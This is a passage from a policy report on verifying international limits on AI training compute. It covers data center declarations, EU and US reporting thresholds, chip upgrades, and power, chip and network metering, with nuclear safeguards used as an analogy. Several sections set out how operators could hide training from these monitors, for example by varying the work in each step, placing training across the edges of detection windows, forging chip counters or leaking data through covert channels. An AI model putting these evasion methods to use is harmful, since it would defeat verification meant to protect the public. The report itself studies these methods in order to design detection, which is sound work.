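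Confidentiality has also been a problem. The EU promised to keep figures for individual sites confidential, but the Netherlands published all of its 2024 forms, according to Uptime Institute (2025), which certifies data centers. In a later analysis of Dutch data, Uptime Institute found that 27 percent of facilities, with 48 percent of the floor space, had not reported their total and IT energy use. These facilities were on average about 2.5 times as large as those that had.

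The second round did not solve these problems. Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) describes that round as "compromised by concerns over confidentiality". If operators hesitate to share energy figures within the EU, they would probably resist giving a rival state's inspectors a floor plan. An AI agreement would need stronger protection against leaks, and its negotiators could not assume that operators would report completely because the law required it.

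More information about individual sites may soon become public. In September 2026, the European Commission proposed a rating scheme for data centers with an IT capacity above 500 kilowatts, and expected the first labels in 2027 (The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026)). The ratings would cover energy and water use but not AI work.

The United States has no comparable national survey yet. On November 27, 2026, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, proposed an annual survey of data centers with an IT design capacity of at least 1 megawatt. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects 1,400 responses a year, each taking about 8.7 hours to prepare.

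The proposal does not say whether operators would have to respond. In March, EIA (2026) launched three voluntary pilot studies, for which it had identified 196 companies. The public can comment on the new survey until January 26, 2027. The agency would publish only aggregate results, under a law that generally restricts such data to statistical purposes. Congress would probably have to change that law before the government could use the same forms in an international declaration.

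The survey would at least define what counts as one site. It would cover separate buildings, clearly marked areas within buildings, and campuses whose buildings share power and cooling, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026). That definition is closer to what inspectors need than Epoch AI's rule of thumb about buildings less than 10 kilometers apart.

Utilities may provide a way to check what operators report. *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026) describes a plan by the grid operator PJM under which large energy users in 13 states could have their power cut during shortages. 商傳媒 reports that federal regulators have since approved a proposal for utilities to list customers that use 50 megawatts or more. If an operator declared 40 megawatts and its utility listed 70, inspectors could investigate the discrepancy.

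The table converts these thresholds to numbers of chips so they are easier to compare, again assuming 2 kilowatts per chip and total power of 1.25 times the IT load.

| Rule | Threshold | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| EU reporting scheme | 500 kW of IT power | 250 |
| Proposed EIA survey | 1 MW of IT power | 500 |
| US list of large power users | 50 MW of total load | 20,000 |

The EU and EIA thresholds are low enough for an agreement on what Baker and colleagues call large-scale computing, which involves thousands of chips. They are much too high for MIRI's draft treaty, whose limit of 16 H100s corresponds to about 23 kilowatts, less than a twentieth of the EU threshold.

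### New chips in the same building

A correct declaration can become outdated without any visible change to the site, because operators replace AI chips every few years while transformers and chillers last for decades. Each new generation of chips performs more computation with the same electricity.

The table shows what the site with 80 megawatts of IT load could hold for each of three generations of Nvidia chips. It uses Nvidia's published figures for the maximum power and 16-bit performance of its eight-chip DGX servers, and adds 14 percent to the servers' power for other IT equipment, as Epoch AI does.

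| Chip | Year announced | Power per server | Chips in 80 MW | Computing in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 6.5 kW | 86,000 | 27,000 |
| H100 | 2022 | 10.2 kW | 55,000 | 55,000 |
| B200 | 2024 | 14.3 kW | 39,000 | 89,000 |

Replacing H100s with B200s would increase the site's computing capacity by 62 percent, and replacing A100s with B200s would more than triple it. The grid connection, generators, chillers and annual electricity bill could stay the same. The number of chips would fall, so a verifier who counted chips without weighting them by performance might record the upgrade as a reduction.

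An upgrade also frees up the old chips. If 55,000 H100s left the site, they could fill another data center of the same size. A new declaration would have to state where they went, and inspectors would have to confirm that they had arrived there or been destroyed.

Outsiders would struggle to notice the change. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site uses, it infers the type from the date the site opened and the chips its owner was acquiring about three months earlier. If it assumed H100s at a site that had switched to B200s, it would underestimate the site's computing capacity by a factor of 1.6, even if its power estimate were perfect. Shipping records might reveal the purchase, but not necessarily which building received the chips.

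The work can also be quick. Nvidia said in 2024 that xAI had started training at its original Colossus site in Memphis 19 days after the first rack arrived. The IAEA often re-examines a plant's design once a year, and an inspector who visited a data center on that schedule could find a site completely different from the one on file.

Inspectors inside the building would see signs of an upgrade even if the operator covered the chips. New equipment that draws 120 kilowatts per rack could fit into about a third as many racks as H100 servers installed four to a rack, leaving much of the floor empty. Such dense racks also need liquid cooling, so workers would have to install pipes and pumps in the hall. A newer server in an old rack would be harder to spot, and inspectors would have to read its model number or test it.

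### What should trigger a new declaration

The main trigger should be computing capacity, with separate triggers for power, cooling and network changes, because a rule based on the type of building would miss upgrades. The percentages and deadlines below are judgments, and the parties to a real agreement would have to negotiate them.

| Change | When to declare it | When to visit |
|---|---|---|
| New building, or 10 percent more power or cooling capacity | On applying for permission, or deciding to build if none is needed | Before builders cover pipes and cables, and before the chips start work |
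| New model of AI chip, or 5 percent more computing capacity | 30 days before delivery | During installation |
| New link between halls or to another site | 30 days before connection | Before anyone turns it on |
| Use of sealed or spare fibers | 7 days before the work | When someone removes the seal |
| Replacement of a broken chip with the same model | In a monthly list | During random checks |

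The 5 percent trigger should be cumulative. Otherwise an operator could add 4 percent each quarter and increase its capacity by 17 percent in a year without declaring a change. At the site with 40,000 B200s, 5 percent would be 2,000 chips, equivalent to about 4,500 H100s. An agreement with limits as low as those in MIRI's draft would need a much smaller trigger, perhaps a single server.

The number of visits looks manageable if the agreement covers only very large sites. If each of the 96 data centers in Epoch AI's database made two notifiable changes a year, inspectors would make 192 visits a year, about a tenth of the number of inspections the IAEA carries out worldwide. This comparison may understate the work, because installing tens of thousands of chips takes weeks and an inspector might have to stay for all of it. A campus with resident inspectors would need few extra visits.

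Elsewhere, the verifier would need unannounced visits to catch changes that nobody declares. Suppose an operator installed undeclared chips for three months and then removed them. With four visits a year, each on an independent random date, the chance that at least one would fall within those three months is:

1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 68 percent

Eight visits would raise it to 90 percent. Seals on hall doors and cameras at the loading dock would help more than extra visits, because they would also cover the days when no inspector was there.

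Satellite images and permits would reveal most new buildings, substations and large outdoor chillers. Inspectors would have to go inside to find a change of chip model, a hall converted from ordinary servers to AI, or a new cable between two networks that the operator had declared separate. They would also have to go inside to find equipment that draws on spare capacity, since it may need nothing new outdoors.

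Even an inspector in the hall could miss changes made in software, because the racks, cables and chillers would still match the declaration. An operator can raise the power limit on every chip or reconfigure a switch, then restore the old settings before the inspector arrives.

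## Whether meters at the boundary can account for computing use

Meters that run continuously could catch some of the changes that inspectors miss between visits. At a nuclear plant's flow key measurement points (KMPs), the operator measures the uranium being accounted for. Computing has no exact counterpart to these points because it happens inside the data center. A verifier could instead meter the chips, electricity and data that cross the boundary and try to estimate how much computing took place inside.

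### Chips at the door

Counting chips at the door is the closest match to a flow key measurement point. If a site starts the month with 40,000 chips, receives 1,200 and ships out 900, inspectors should find 40,300 at the end. As with sealed fuel assemblies, any other result means a chip or a record is missing.

The door record also shows when each chip arrived, which limits how much work it can have done. A chip that arrives at the start of day 11 in a 30-day month can run for at most 480 hours that month. The 1,200 new chips could therefore add at most 576,000 chip-hours to the month's account.

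Repairs would cause frequent traffic through the site's door. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* converts this to about one interruption per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a site with 40,000 chips would have about 19 interruptions a day, although many would need only a restart.

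Like a chip register, even a perfect door record would not show what the chips had done.

### Why electricity does not give a count of operations

Nuclear operators can calculate a reactor's plutonium production from its heat output because the ratio of the two is fairly stable for a given type of reactor. A verifier would like a similarly stable ratio between electricity and computing.

Baker and colleagues explain why there is no simple way to convert a chip's power use into a number of operations. A chip's utilization can be anywhere from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. The chip uses power to perform operations and to move data to and from memory, and loses some through leakage. The energy for each operation depends on the number format and, to a lesser extent, on the numbers themselves. Raising the clock speed increases the number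 of operations in proportion, but power rises at a different rate. The weather can also matter, as Meta found when its training speed varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day.

Training software also repeats some calculations, because repeating them can be faster than fetching stored results from memory. The repeats use electricity but do not count toward the operations the model requires. Researchers therefore distinguish model utilization, which counts each required operation once, from hardware utilization, which also counts the repeats.

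### Three ways to draw up the account

Baker and colleagues propose three ways to compare the computing a site did with the computing its operator declared.

| Option | Total computing at the site | Computing that the declarations explain |
|---|---|---|
| A. Assume efficient work | Active chip-hours | Declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × model utilization) |
| B. Estimate operations from power | Hardware operations | Declared model operations × (hardware utilization ÷ model utilization) |
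| C. Match physical signatures | Active chip-hours | Chip-hours with the power or network pattern expected from the declared work |

In each case, the verifier subtracts the explained computing from the total. A small remainder means the operator can't have done much undeclared work on those chips. All three options also require a separate check that the declared work took place, for example by rerunning samples of it.

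Options A and C need a count of active chip-hours. Chip-hours are the easiest thing to measure because they are a coarse unit and the industry already bills by them. Baker and colleagues suggest putting electricity meters on the power distribution units that feed the servers, and protecting the meters with cameras and tamper-evident packaging.

### One month at a site with 40,000 chips

Suppose a site has 40,000 chips that all run for 720 hours, a 30-day month. The total is:

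40,000 × 720 = 28.8 million chip-hours

The operator declares 4 × 10²⁵ model operations. Each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak of an H100 at 16-bit precision. If the verifier assumes 45 percent utilization, the declared work explains:

4 × 10²⁵ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 3,600 × 0.45) ≈ 24.7 million chip-hours

At 40 percent, it explains more, because less efficient chips take longer to do the same work:

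4 × 10²⁵ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 3,600 × 0.40) ≈ 27.8 million chip-hours

The unexplained part falls from 4.1 million chip-hours to 1.0 million, although nothing at the site has changed. At 38.6 percent it would disappear.

The difference of 3.1 million chip-hours is 11 percent of the total, equivalent to about 4,300 chips running all month. The IAEA expects even plutonium reprocessing plants to close their balances to within about 1 percent. Better electricity meters would not reduce this error, because it comes from the assumed utilization.

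How much this matters depends on the agreement's compute limit. At 45 percent utilization, 4.1 million chip-hours could supply about 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about 7 percent of a run of 10²⁶ operations, but nearly seven times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training.

Baker and colleagues would have the verifier assume high utilization. If the verifier assumed 40 percent and the operator secretly achieved 45, the operator would have 3.1 million spare chip-hours that the account treated as explained. A high figure prevents this but penalizes honest operators with less efficient software. An operator that achieved only 40 percent could not explain 3.1 million chip-hours to a verifier who assumed 45.

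Baker and colleagues suggest limiting false alarms by estimating the best utilization achievable in practice rather than a theoretical maximum. The verifier could also help a less efficient operator improve its software. This would be an awkward transfer of technology between rivals, although the gains would be limited because training commonly reaches about 50 percent utilization already.

An operator could also cheat by exaggerating the work it declares. It might report the same workload twice, submit code containing calculations it never ran, or declare answers from a large model when it had found a way to predict them with less computing. The verifier could look for duplicates, analyze the code and ask for intermediate results. Baker and colleagues expect the unused calculations to be the hardest to catch.

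### How much work can hide behind the same electricity bill

For option B, the verifier multiplies the chips' power by an estimate of how many operations the chips perform per joule, then adds up the results over the month. Suppose this gives 5 × 10²⁵ hardware operations and the operator has declared 4 × 10²⁵ model operations. If the agreement allowed no repeated calculations, 10²⁵ operations would be unexplained. If it allowed 20 percent more hardware operations than model operations, only 0.2 × 10²⁵ would be unexplained. Option B suits inference better than training, because banning repeated calculations would make training substantially less efficient, while inference does not normally need them.

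Baker and colleagues thought in 2025 that it might be feasible to estimate operations per joule with small errors for any given workload. Later measurements were less encouraging. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested an Nvidia A100 with different kinds of arithmetic. The most energy-intensive kind used 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation and the least intensive used 0.786, a factor of 25. Most of the difference came from the number format.

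Checking the number format helps but is not enough. A 16-bit operation still used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the values being multiplied. An operator could run its declared work near the low end, while the verifier would have to accept energy use at the high end. The operator could use the difference to run hidden 8-bit operations, at about 0.51 picojoules each.

If the declared work uses a share *h* of the chip's capacity, two limits apply to the hidden work, both as a share of that capacity:

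Energy limit = *h* × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26

Capacity limit = (1 − *h*) × 2

The 0.26 comes from uncertainty about how much power the chip draws when idle. The factor of 2 is there because an A100 can perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. As declared work increases, more hidden operations could go undetected, but the chip has less time to perform them. The two limits are equal, at about 1.16, when *h* is 0.42. In the worst case, the meter therefore can't rule out that the chip performed more hidden operations than it could have performed in 16-bit arithmetic over the whole period.

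That is an upper bound that a real operator might not be able to reach. But Kimpson and colleagues also carried out such an attack. Their cheating run used the same total energy as an honest one while performing hidden operations equal to 41 percent of the chip's capacity.

The upper bound falls if the verifier has more information or can assume more about the cheater. Each row of the table includes the conditions in the rows above it.

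| Added condition | Most hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The verifier has checked the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The verifier knows the clock speed and has rerun the declared work to measure its energy cost | 0.34 |
| The hidden work costs at least as much energy as the AI workloads tested | 0.071 |
| The chip was already loaded and running, so its idle power is better known | 0.059 |

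No verifier could obtain the last figure today. Kimpson and colleagues know of no deployable way to check the clock speed independently, and without that check, rerunning the work leaves the bound at about 1. An antenna beside the rack might eventually pick up the clock signal. The third condition is an assumption about the cheater, but a reasonable one. In the tests, the hidden operations that used the least energy multiplied zeros, which is useless, while a piece of a real language model used about five times as much energy per operation.

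The researchers also took their energy readings from the chip's own counter, which a verifier could not trust. They don't yet have a formula for a whole site, where an operator could spread declared and hidden work unevenly over thousands of chips. For now, an electricity meter can show that a site used too little electricity to have done a certain amount of computing, but it can't reliably count operations.

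### Recognizing work by its power pattern

Option C uses the shape of the power signal instead of the total. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, ran the first test of this idea with an external sensor. A probe clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 recorded 23.4 hours of current. Software learned the current patterns of the declared work, which was inference and idling, and flagged five-second windows that differed from them.

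The monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In one test, short periods of training alternated with inference. The monitor detected all 188 training periods, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That false alarm rate is low for one chip, but across 40,000 chips it would produce about 4,500 false alarms an hour. A verifier could ignore alarms unless they came from many chips at once, since a large training run needs many chips, but Kimpson did not test this. The experiment also used a very small model, with 168 million parameters, and did not include an operator who adjusted the disguise to fool this particular monitor.

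The recording of permitted work is another weakness, because the verifier has to make it on the operator's own hardware. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor sounded the alarm for 99.97 percent of idle time, which made the mistake obvious. Adding a little training was much more dangerous, because when 18 windows of it were added to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one run in which training and inference shared the chip. It still detected undisguised training, so a simple test would not have revealed the problem.

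A verifier could instead use software to recognize training directly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded 17 AI models and 25 other workloads on an H200. According to Kimpson, their software distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for types of model it had not been trained on. One disguise reduced detection to 48–88 percent, but a second test, designed to detect each update to the model, restored it to at least 98 percent.

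### One site meter or thousands of small ones

Both experiments clamped a probe to a single chip's power cable, but many AI chips sit directly on a server board and have no cable of their own. Baker and colleagues note that measuring each one precisely might require a redesigned server, with a device between every chip and its power supply. Meters farther from the chips are much easier to install, but their readings include the power used by more equipment.

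| Position of the meter | Meters for 40,000 chips | Other equipment in the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Main supply | A few | Cooling, power losses, lighting and all other computing equipment |
| Supply to the data halls | A few per hall | Ordinary servers, storage, network equipment |
| Rack of 72 chips | About 556 | Ordinary processors, network links and power supplies in the rack |
| Server with 8 chips | 5,000 | The server's ordinary processors, memory and network cards |
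| Individual chip | 40,000 | None |

The site described earlier draws 100 megawatts, 80 of them for computing equipment. If its 40,000 chips draw 1.2 kilowatts each, they use 48 megawatts. With only a main meter, the verifier has to estimate the other 52. A 5 percent error in that estimate would be 2.6 megawatts, enough to power about 2,200 more chips. A second set of meters, on the supply to the halls, would measure the 80 megawatts directly and leave only 32 to estimate. A 5 percent error would then be enough to power about 1,300 more chips.

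Comparing readings from the two sets of meters also gives the ratio of total power to IT load, here 1.25, so the operator could not exaggerate how much power its cooling uses. Inspectors would still have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read the meters on site under the owner's supervision, as the IAEA does with its own devices. The owner could take apart a random sample of the meters to check that they contain only metering equipment.

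A site meter may also be able to detect the rhythm of training. In a large run, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging gradients about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in step. Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes software that tracks this rhythm even as it drifts. The meter must take at least two readings a second, so one that recorded a total every 15 minutes would miss the pattern.

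In simulations, the software detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a 1 percent false alarm rate. Of eight ways to disguise a run, only one worked well: varying the amount of work in each step to an extreme degree. This hid the run in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the software caught at least 87 percent of such runs. In small training tests, producing an equally good model with this disguise took 93 to 267 percent more computing.

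These results come from simulated power data. The simulation gave the main job 90 percent of the AI workload's peak power and treated small background training runs as normal, so it does not show whether a site meter could find a secret run on a tenth of the chips. Kimpson and colleagues also acknowledge that other equipment that draws power in a similar rhythm could set off the alarm.

### A gateway on the uplink

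A verifier can learn even less about computing from the amount of data crossing the uplink than from electricity use. A site with 100,000 chips serving chatbot users might send out 40 gigabytes a second. At that rate, a 2-terabyte model that took months to train could leave in 50 seconds. To tell the two apart, the verifier would need to know what the data was, which the operator would not want to reveal.

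*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya et al., April 2026) proposes a gateway for this purpose. Every link between the AI cluster and the outside world would have to pass through such a gateway, which is one way to build the digital perimeter described earlier.

1. The gateway replaces details that could carry a secret message, such as connection numbers, with random values. It also releases the data on a fixed schedule, so the operator can't send signals through the timing.
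2. For each group of data packets, it calculates a hash, which is the kind of short code described earlier, and sends the verifier only that. The operator keeps the original data.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which recalculates the hashes and reruns the work without showing the data to the verifier.

For example, suppose each hash covers 150 packets, with one token of output in each. If a model gives one answer of 120 tokens and another of 70, the first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. When the verifier picks that hash, the operator has to provide both prompts and both answers. The facility should get the same 150 packets and the same hash.

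Hashing each token separately would not keep the contents secret, because the verifier could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary and find the matches. Covering at least ten tokens with each hash would make this impractical.

Each side would rely on its own devices and watch what the other side's devices sent, so the two would not have to agree on a processor they both trusted. This is useful because someone could alter a chip during manufacture in ways that are nearly impossible to detect. Glass splitters would copy the light in the fibers, so the operator could see every hash sent to the verifier and check that nothing else was leaving. To choose the random values, each side would commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway would combine the two.

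Under deliberately wasteful assumptions, a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce about 1,260 petabytes of outgoing data a year. The hard drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. Cankaya estimates that the equipment itself would cost $885,000 for a site with 200,000 chips, even with 100 times the expected traffic, or about 0.01 percent of the cost of a site like the original Colossus. Taps on the network inside the site would cost more, roughly 0.2 to 1.5 percent of the data center's cost.

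### What the gateway assumes and leaves out

Like any digital perimeter, the design works only if data has no other way out, and the proposal leaves the physical monitoring needed to ensure this to others. It focuses on sites that answer customers' requests, and does not cover how to rerun the work accurately, judge whether it was allowed, or find undeclared data centers.

The gateway also can't prevent a secret training run inside the site. It is meant to stop the operator from getting the results out through the monitored links. To rule out a secret run, the verifier would have to show that the confirmed work left the chips no time for one. That requires the chip-hour account, which is subject to uncertainty about utilization.

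Covert channels are a known limit. If the operator can make changes to a model's answers that are small enough to pass as rounding errors in a rerun, a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a terabyte in under three days. More exact reruns would reduce the leak.

As of April 2026, nobody had demonstrated the gateway in hardware, and its designers called it "conceptual for now". Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, about one 8,000th of the 40 gigabytes a second in the example above. The parts do exist, however. Germany's stock exchange uses similar taps to record trades, and other researchers have built devices that clean up network traffic at 100 gigabits a second. The designers expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

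*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues for going further, with a record that can identify every pass of data through a model. It holds that totals, such as the number of training operations, are not enough to detect secret AI development or use. This argument is convincing for an agreement on which models a state may use and for what, since a permitted model and a forbidden one can need the same amount of computing. For a cap on training, totals would still be useful, provided the margin of error was well below the cap.

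More detailed records would not settle every dispute. Cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray could each cause a hash mismatch, and the two sides would need to agree in advance how to investigate. Nuclear inspectors face a similar question when material is unaccounted for, but they have decades of data on normal measurement errors.

### Which nuclear functions the meters can perform

| Nuclear function | Chips at the door | Electricity | Data on the uplink |
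|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring flow, as at a flow KMP | Yes, for chips | Energy only | Data only |
| Checking the stock | Yes, together with a count inside | Only a rough limit on how many chips are running | No |
| Estimating production, as from a reactor's heat | Only the maximum chip-hours | Loosely | No, but reruns can confirm declared work |
| Surveillance between inspections | Yes, for equipment | Yes, for unusual activity | Yes, for data that leaves by a monitored link |
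| Finding undeclared sites | No | No | No |

Only the chips have a proper material balance. To account for computing, the verifier would have to combine readings from the meters. Suppose the operator in the worked example says that its 4.1 million unexplained chip-hours were idle time, equivalent to about 5,700 chips sitting idle all month. If an idle chip draws 0.9 kilowatts less than a busy one, the racks should have drawn about 5 megawatts less on average than they would with every chip busy. If the power readings don't show that reduction, the verifier could ask for the stored data behind that month's hashes and rerun a larger sample. The operator might have inefficient software, or it might have trained a model that was still inside the building.

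## How to declare data centers with mixed uses and many tenants

A data center that mixes AI with other work needs a way to tell the two apart, and one with many tenants needs rules on who declares what. Without these, an operator with millions of unexplained chip-hours might say that the chips were simulating the weather, which AI chips can do, and a verifier who can check only AI work could not test the claim. The operator might also say that it rented the chips to a customer and doesn't know what the customer did with them. Some sites have only one of these problems. A national laboratory may run AI and physics simulations for a single owner, and an AI cloud may rent all its chips to different companies for much the same kind of work.

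### Work other than AI

Baker and colleagues list five ways to handle non-AI work on AI chips. The table applies them to a weather simulation.

| Option | What the operator or verifier would do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Move it | Run the simulation on ordinary processors | Slow or costly for programs written for GPUs |
| Replace it | Forecast with a neural network, and verify that as AI work | Possible only for some tasks |
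| Verify it by its own method | Store intermediate results and rerun a sample | Each kind of program may need a new method |
| Classify it | Examine the code, the movement of data or the layout of the cluster | An operator can disguise training |
| Inspect it openly | Show inspectors the code and results | Unsuitable for secret work |

Moving non-AI work off AI chips would make the accounts simplest. Websites, databases and email already run mostly on ordinary processors, so the change would mainly affect scientists, engineers and film studios who use GPUs for simulation and rendering. An agreement could presume that every AI chip does AI work and require the operator to prove any exceptions.

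The proof need not be expensive. Suppose an operator attributes a tenth of a month's 28.8 million chip-hours to weather simulations. The verifier divides this work into 28,800 stretches of 100 chip-hours each and reruns 60 of them, chosen at random. If the operator had secretly replaced 5 percent of the stretches with training, the chance of picking at least one would be:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 percent

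The reruns would take 6,000 chip-hours. A cheater who replaced only 1 percent would have a better than even chance of escaping detection, but would gain 28,800 chip-hours.

### Sorting work by its physical traces

Classification would be less intrusive because nobody would have to hand over code. The idea of assigning it to cloud companies comes from *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that providers verify customers' identities, classify their workloads and count the computing they use. Providers already bill by usage and can see roughly how hard each machine is working, so they could do much of this without reading a customer's models or data.

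*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested how well the classification step works. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of the counters built into Nvidia chips once a second. These counters record power, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and data traffic. The 1,404 runs covered nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, and included 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 others, such as scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering.

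Their software correctly labeled 98.2 percent of 30-second windows as training or not training. It caught 98.9 percent of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the rest. That error rate matters when secret training is rare. If 60 of a site's 6,000 chips were training secretly, the software would flag about 59 of them, along with:

5,940 × 0.0306 ≈ 182 other chips

Only about one flag in four would be correct, so investigators would do better to look for repeated flags on groups of chips rented by one customer.

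Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds trying to disguise training and then improving the software to catch it. In the last round, the attacker knew how the software worked. One trick was to place four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second windows, so that neither window consisted mostly of training. Such tricks initially evaded detection up to 94 percent of the time. After they retrained the software on some of these tricks, it caught 43 to 87 percent of the training hidden by tricks left out of the retraining. When the disguised training used several chips, the software caught at least 99.6 percent of it. This is encouraging because large runs need many chips, but the tests used no more than eight.

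The current probes and site power meter described earlier also identified most undisguised training, but they were tested only on a single H200 or a simulated site. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried made training 28 to 69 percent slower.

Kimpson's monitor needs a recording of every permitted workload, so it suits a hall that runs the same few models for months. In a public cloud, where customers bring new programs every day, the recordings would never be complete. Updating them carelessly can also make the monitor miss training. The monitor learns what permitted work looks like from one set of recordings and sets its alarm threshold from another. When Kimpson included idling in the second set but not the first, the monitor missed all 188 hidden training periods and raised no alarms on permitted work. A test with known training exposed the fault, because the monitor flagged only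 0.17 percent of it.

A site meter is less suitable for a mixed site. Kimpson and colleagues warn that repetitive scientific programs, large batches of inference or permitted fine-tuning could set it off, and the meter would not show which tenant was responsible.

Each test included only a small part of what cloud customers run. The results support using classification to decide which jobs to examine, but an agreement should not let an operator exempt chip-hours from the accounts on that evidence alone.

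### What landlords, cloud operators and customers know

Three companies may share responsibility for one AI chip. A landlord owns the building and supplies power and cooling. A cloud operator installs the servers and rents them out, and a customer runs programs on them. Sometimes one large technology company fills all three roles.

| Party | What it normally knows | What it could declare | What it may not know |
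|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Floor plan, leases, power to each hall, deliveries | Halls, tenants, electrical and cooling capacity | Chip models, network layout, what the chips do |
| Cloud operator | Servers, serial numbers, network, customers' accounts | Chip inventory, chip-hours per customer, type of work | The customer's real owner, models and data |
| Customer | Models, data, code and purpose | Training runs, model operations, intermediate results | Which building its chips are in |

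The landlord should therefore file the design declaration, and the cloud operator should file the chip account. Customers would need to declare only large jobs, which the verifier could match to the operator's records by account and date. If a customer declared 500,000 chip-hours but the operator had billed it for 700,000, one of them would have to explain the difference.

A reseller may rent 1,000 chips from a cloud operator and rent them on to 50 customers, but the operator's records would list only the reseller. The agreement could require resellers to pass on their customers' names, or treat them as operators. A customer can also split a run among several operators to stay below each one's reporting threshold. Rahman and Tajdari note that the usual countermeasure depends on each operator being able to classify the work on its own chips. Someone would also have to combine the operators'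 reports.

Operators can also cheat in ways that cloud customers cannot. A customer controls its own programs but not the underlying system that reads the chip's counters, so the operator can use those counters to check on customers. The operator controls the whole system and could forge the readings. According to Rahman and Tajdari, a verifier could trust the counters only if tamper-resistant hardware read them, the data were signed when sent, and the monitoring software were protected against changes. An outside probe does not rely on the operator's readings, but the verifier needs access to the servers to install and protect it.

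The operator may not judge its customers neutrally. Rahman and Tajdari expect cloud companies to prefer a detection setting that rarely flags legitimate customers, whereas a regulator looking for secret training would accept more false alarms. The agreement would have to specify the setting, or operators could compete for customers by monitoring them less closely.

### One building with three halls

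Suppose a landlord leases out a building with 24 megawatts of IT load. An AI company has 6,000 chips in a 12-megawatt hall. A cloud company uses 8 megawatts, mostly for ordinary servers, but also has 400 AI chips for rent. A government ministry uses the remaining 4 megawatts and will not say what it does there.

At 2 kilowatts per AI chip, the cloud hall can power 4,000 chips and the government hall 2,000. The verifier could draw the boundary in three ways.

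| Boundary | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Whole building, one account | Total power, everything that passes the loading dock, the 6,400 declared chips | Chips moving between halls, and the contents of the government hall if it stays closed |
| AI hall only | The 6,000 chips, their power use and their outside connections | Another 12 megawatts of computing, enough for 6,000 more chips |
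| Three linked accounts | Moves between halls, power to each hall, the chips in both commercial halls | What the government hall computes, and possibly how many chips it has |

The single account depends on the cooperation of the most secretive tenant. If the ministry refuses entry and its deliveries pass through the dock unopened, the verifier can't close the balance for the building. The total power reading won't help much, because it combines three kinds of work.

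An account for the AI hall alone is cheaper and protects the other tenants, but the AI company could run a cable through the wall or rent the cloud company's chips under another name. If a chip moved from the AI hall to the cloud hall, the records would show it leaving but would not show it arriving.

Three linked accounts are the best choice. The AI hall would have a full account of its chips and computing. Its electricity meter should be between the hall and any batteries, since energy storage could smooth out the rhythm of power use during training (Kimpson and colleagues). The cloud company would list its 400 AI chips and the customers using them, and inspectors would open a random sample of its other racks to look for more AI chips.

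The government hall could have an account that covers only its boundary, like the special area that the IAEA can draw around a sensitive process. Inspectors would check the hall before the ministry moved in, seal unused cable ducts and meter the power. Ministry staff could open each delivery in front of an inspector, just far enough to show whether it contained AI chips. If the ministry had moved in years earlier, the verifier might know only that the hall has enough power for at most 2,000 chips.

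Whether that is good enough depends on the agreement's training limit. If all 2,000 were B200s running at 50 percent utilization, they could reach the level banned in MIRI's draft treaty in about 2.6 days and 10²⁶ operations in about 260 days. The closed hall would therefore defeat the draft treaty's limit, but an agreement limiting only the very largest runs would still mostly work unless the state had many such halls. Moving the ministry to another building would simplify the account, but the state might then want to leave that building off its declaration.

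Even identifying a government tenant could be dangerous. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East on March 1. Iranian state media said the Bahrain center was targeted because it supported US military and intelligence operations. A state would have good reason to give tenants' names only to the verifier, or to list a government tenant as "closed tenant" and declare only its floor area and power supply.

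### A US rule that depends on the customer

A US export rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, already treats data centers differently depending on their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, wants to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they can't freely import. BIS (2026) describes the rule as aligning controls on remote access with those on physical shipments.

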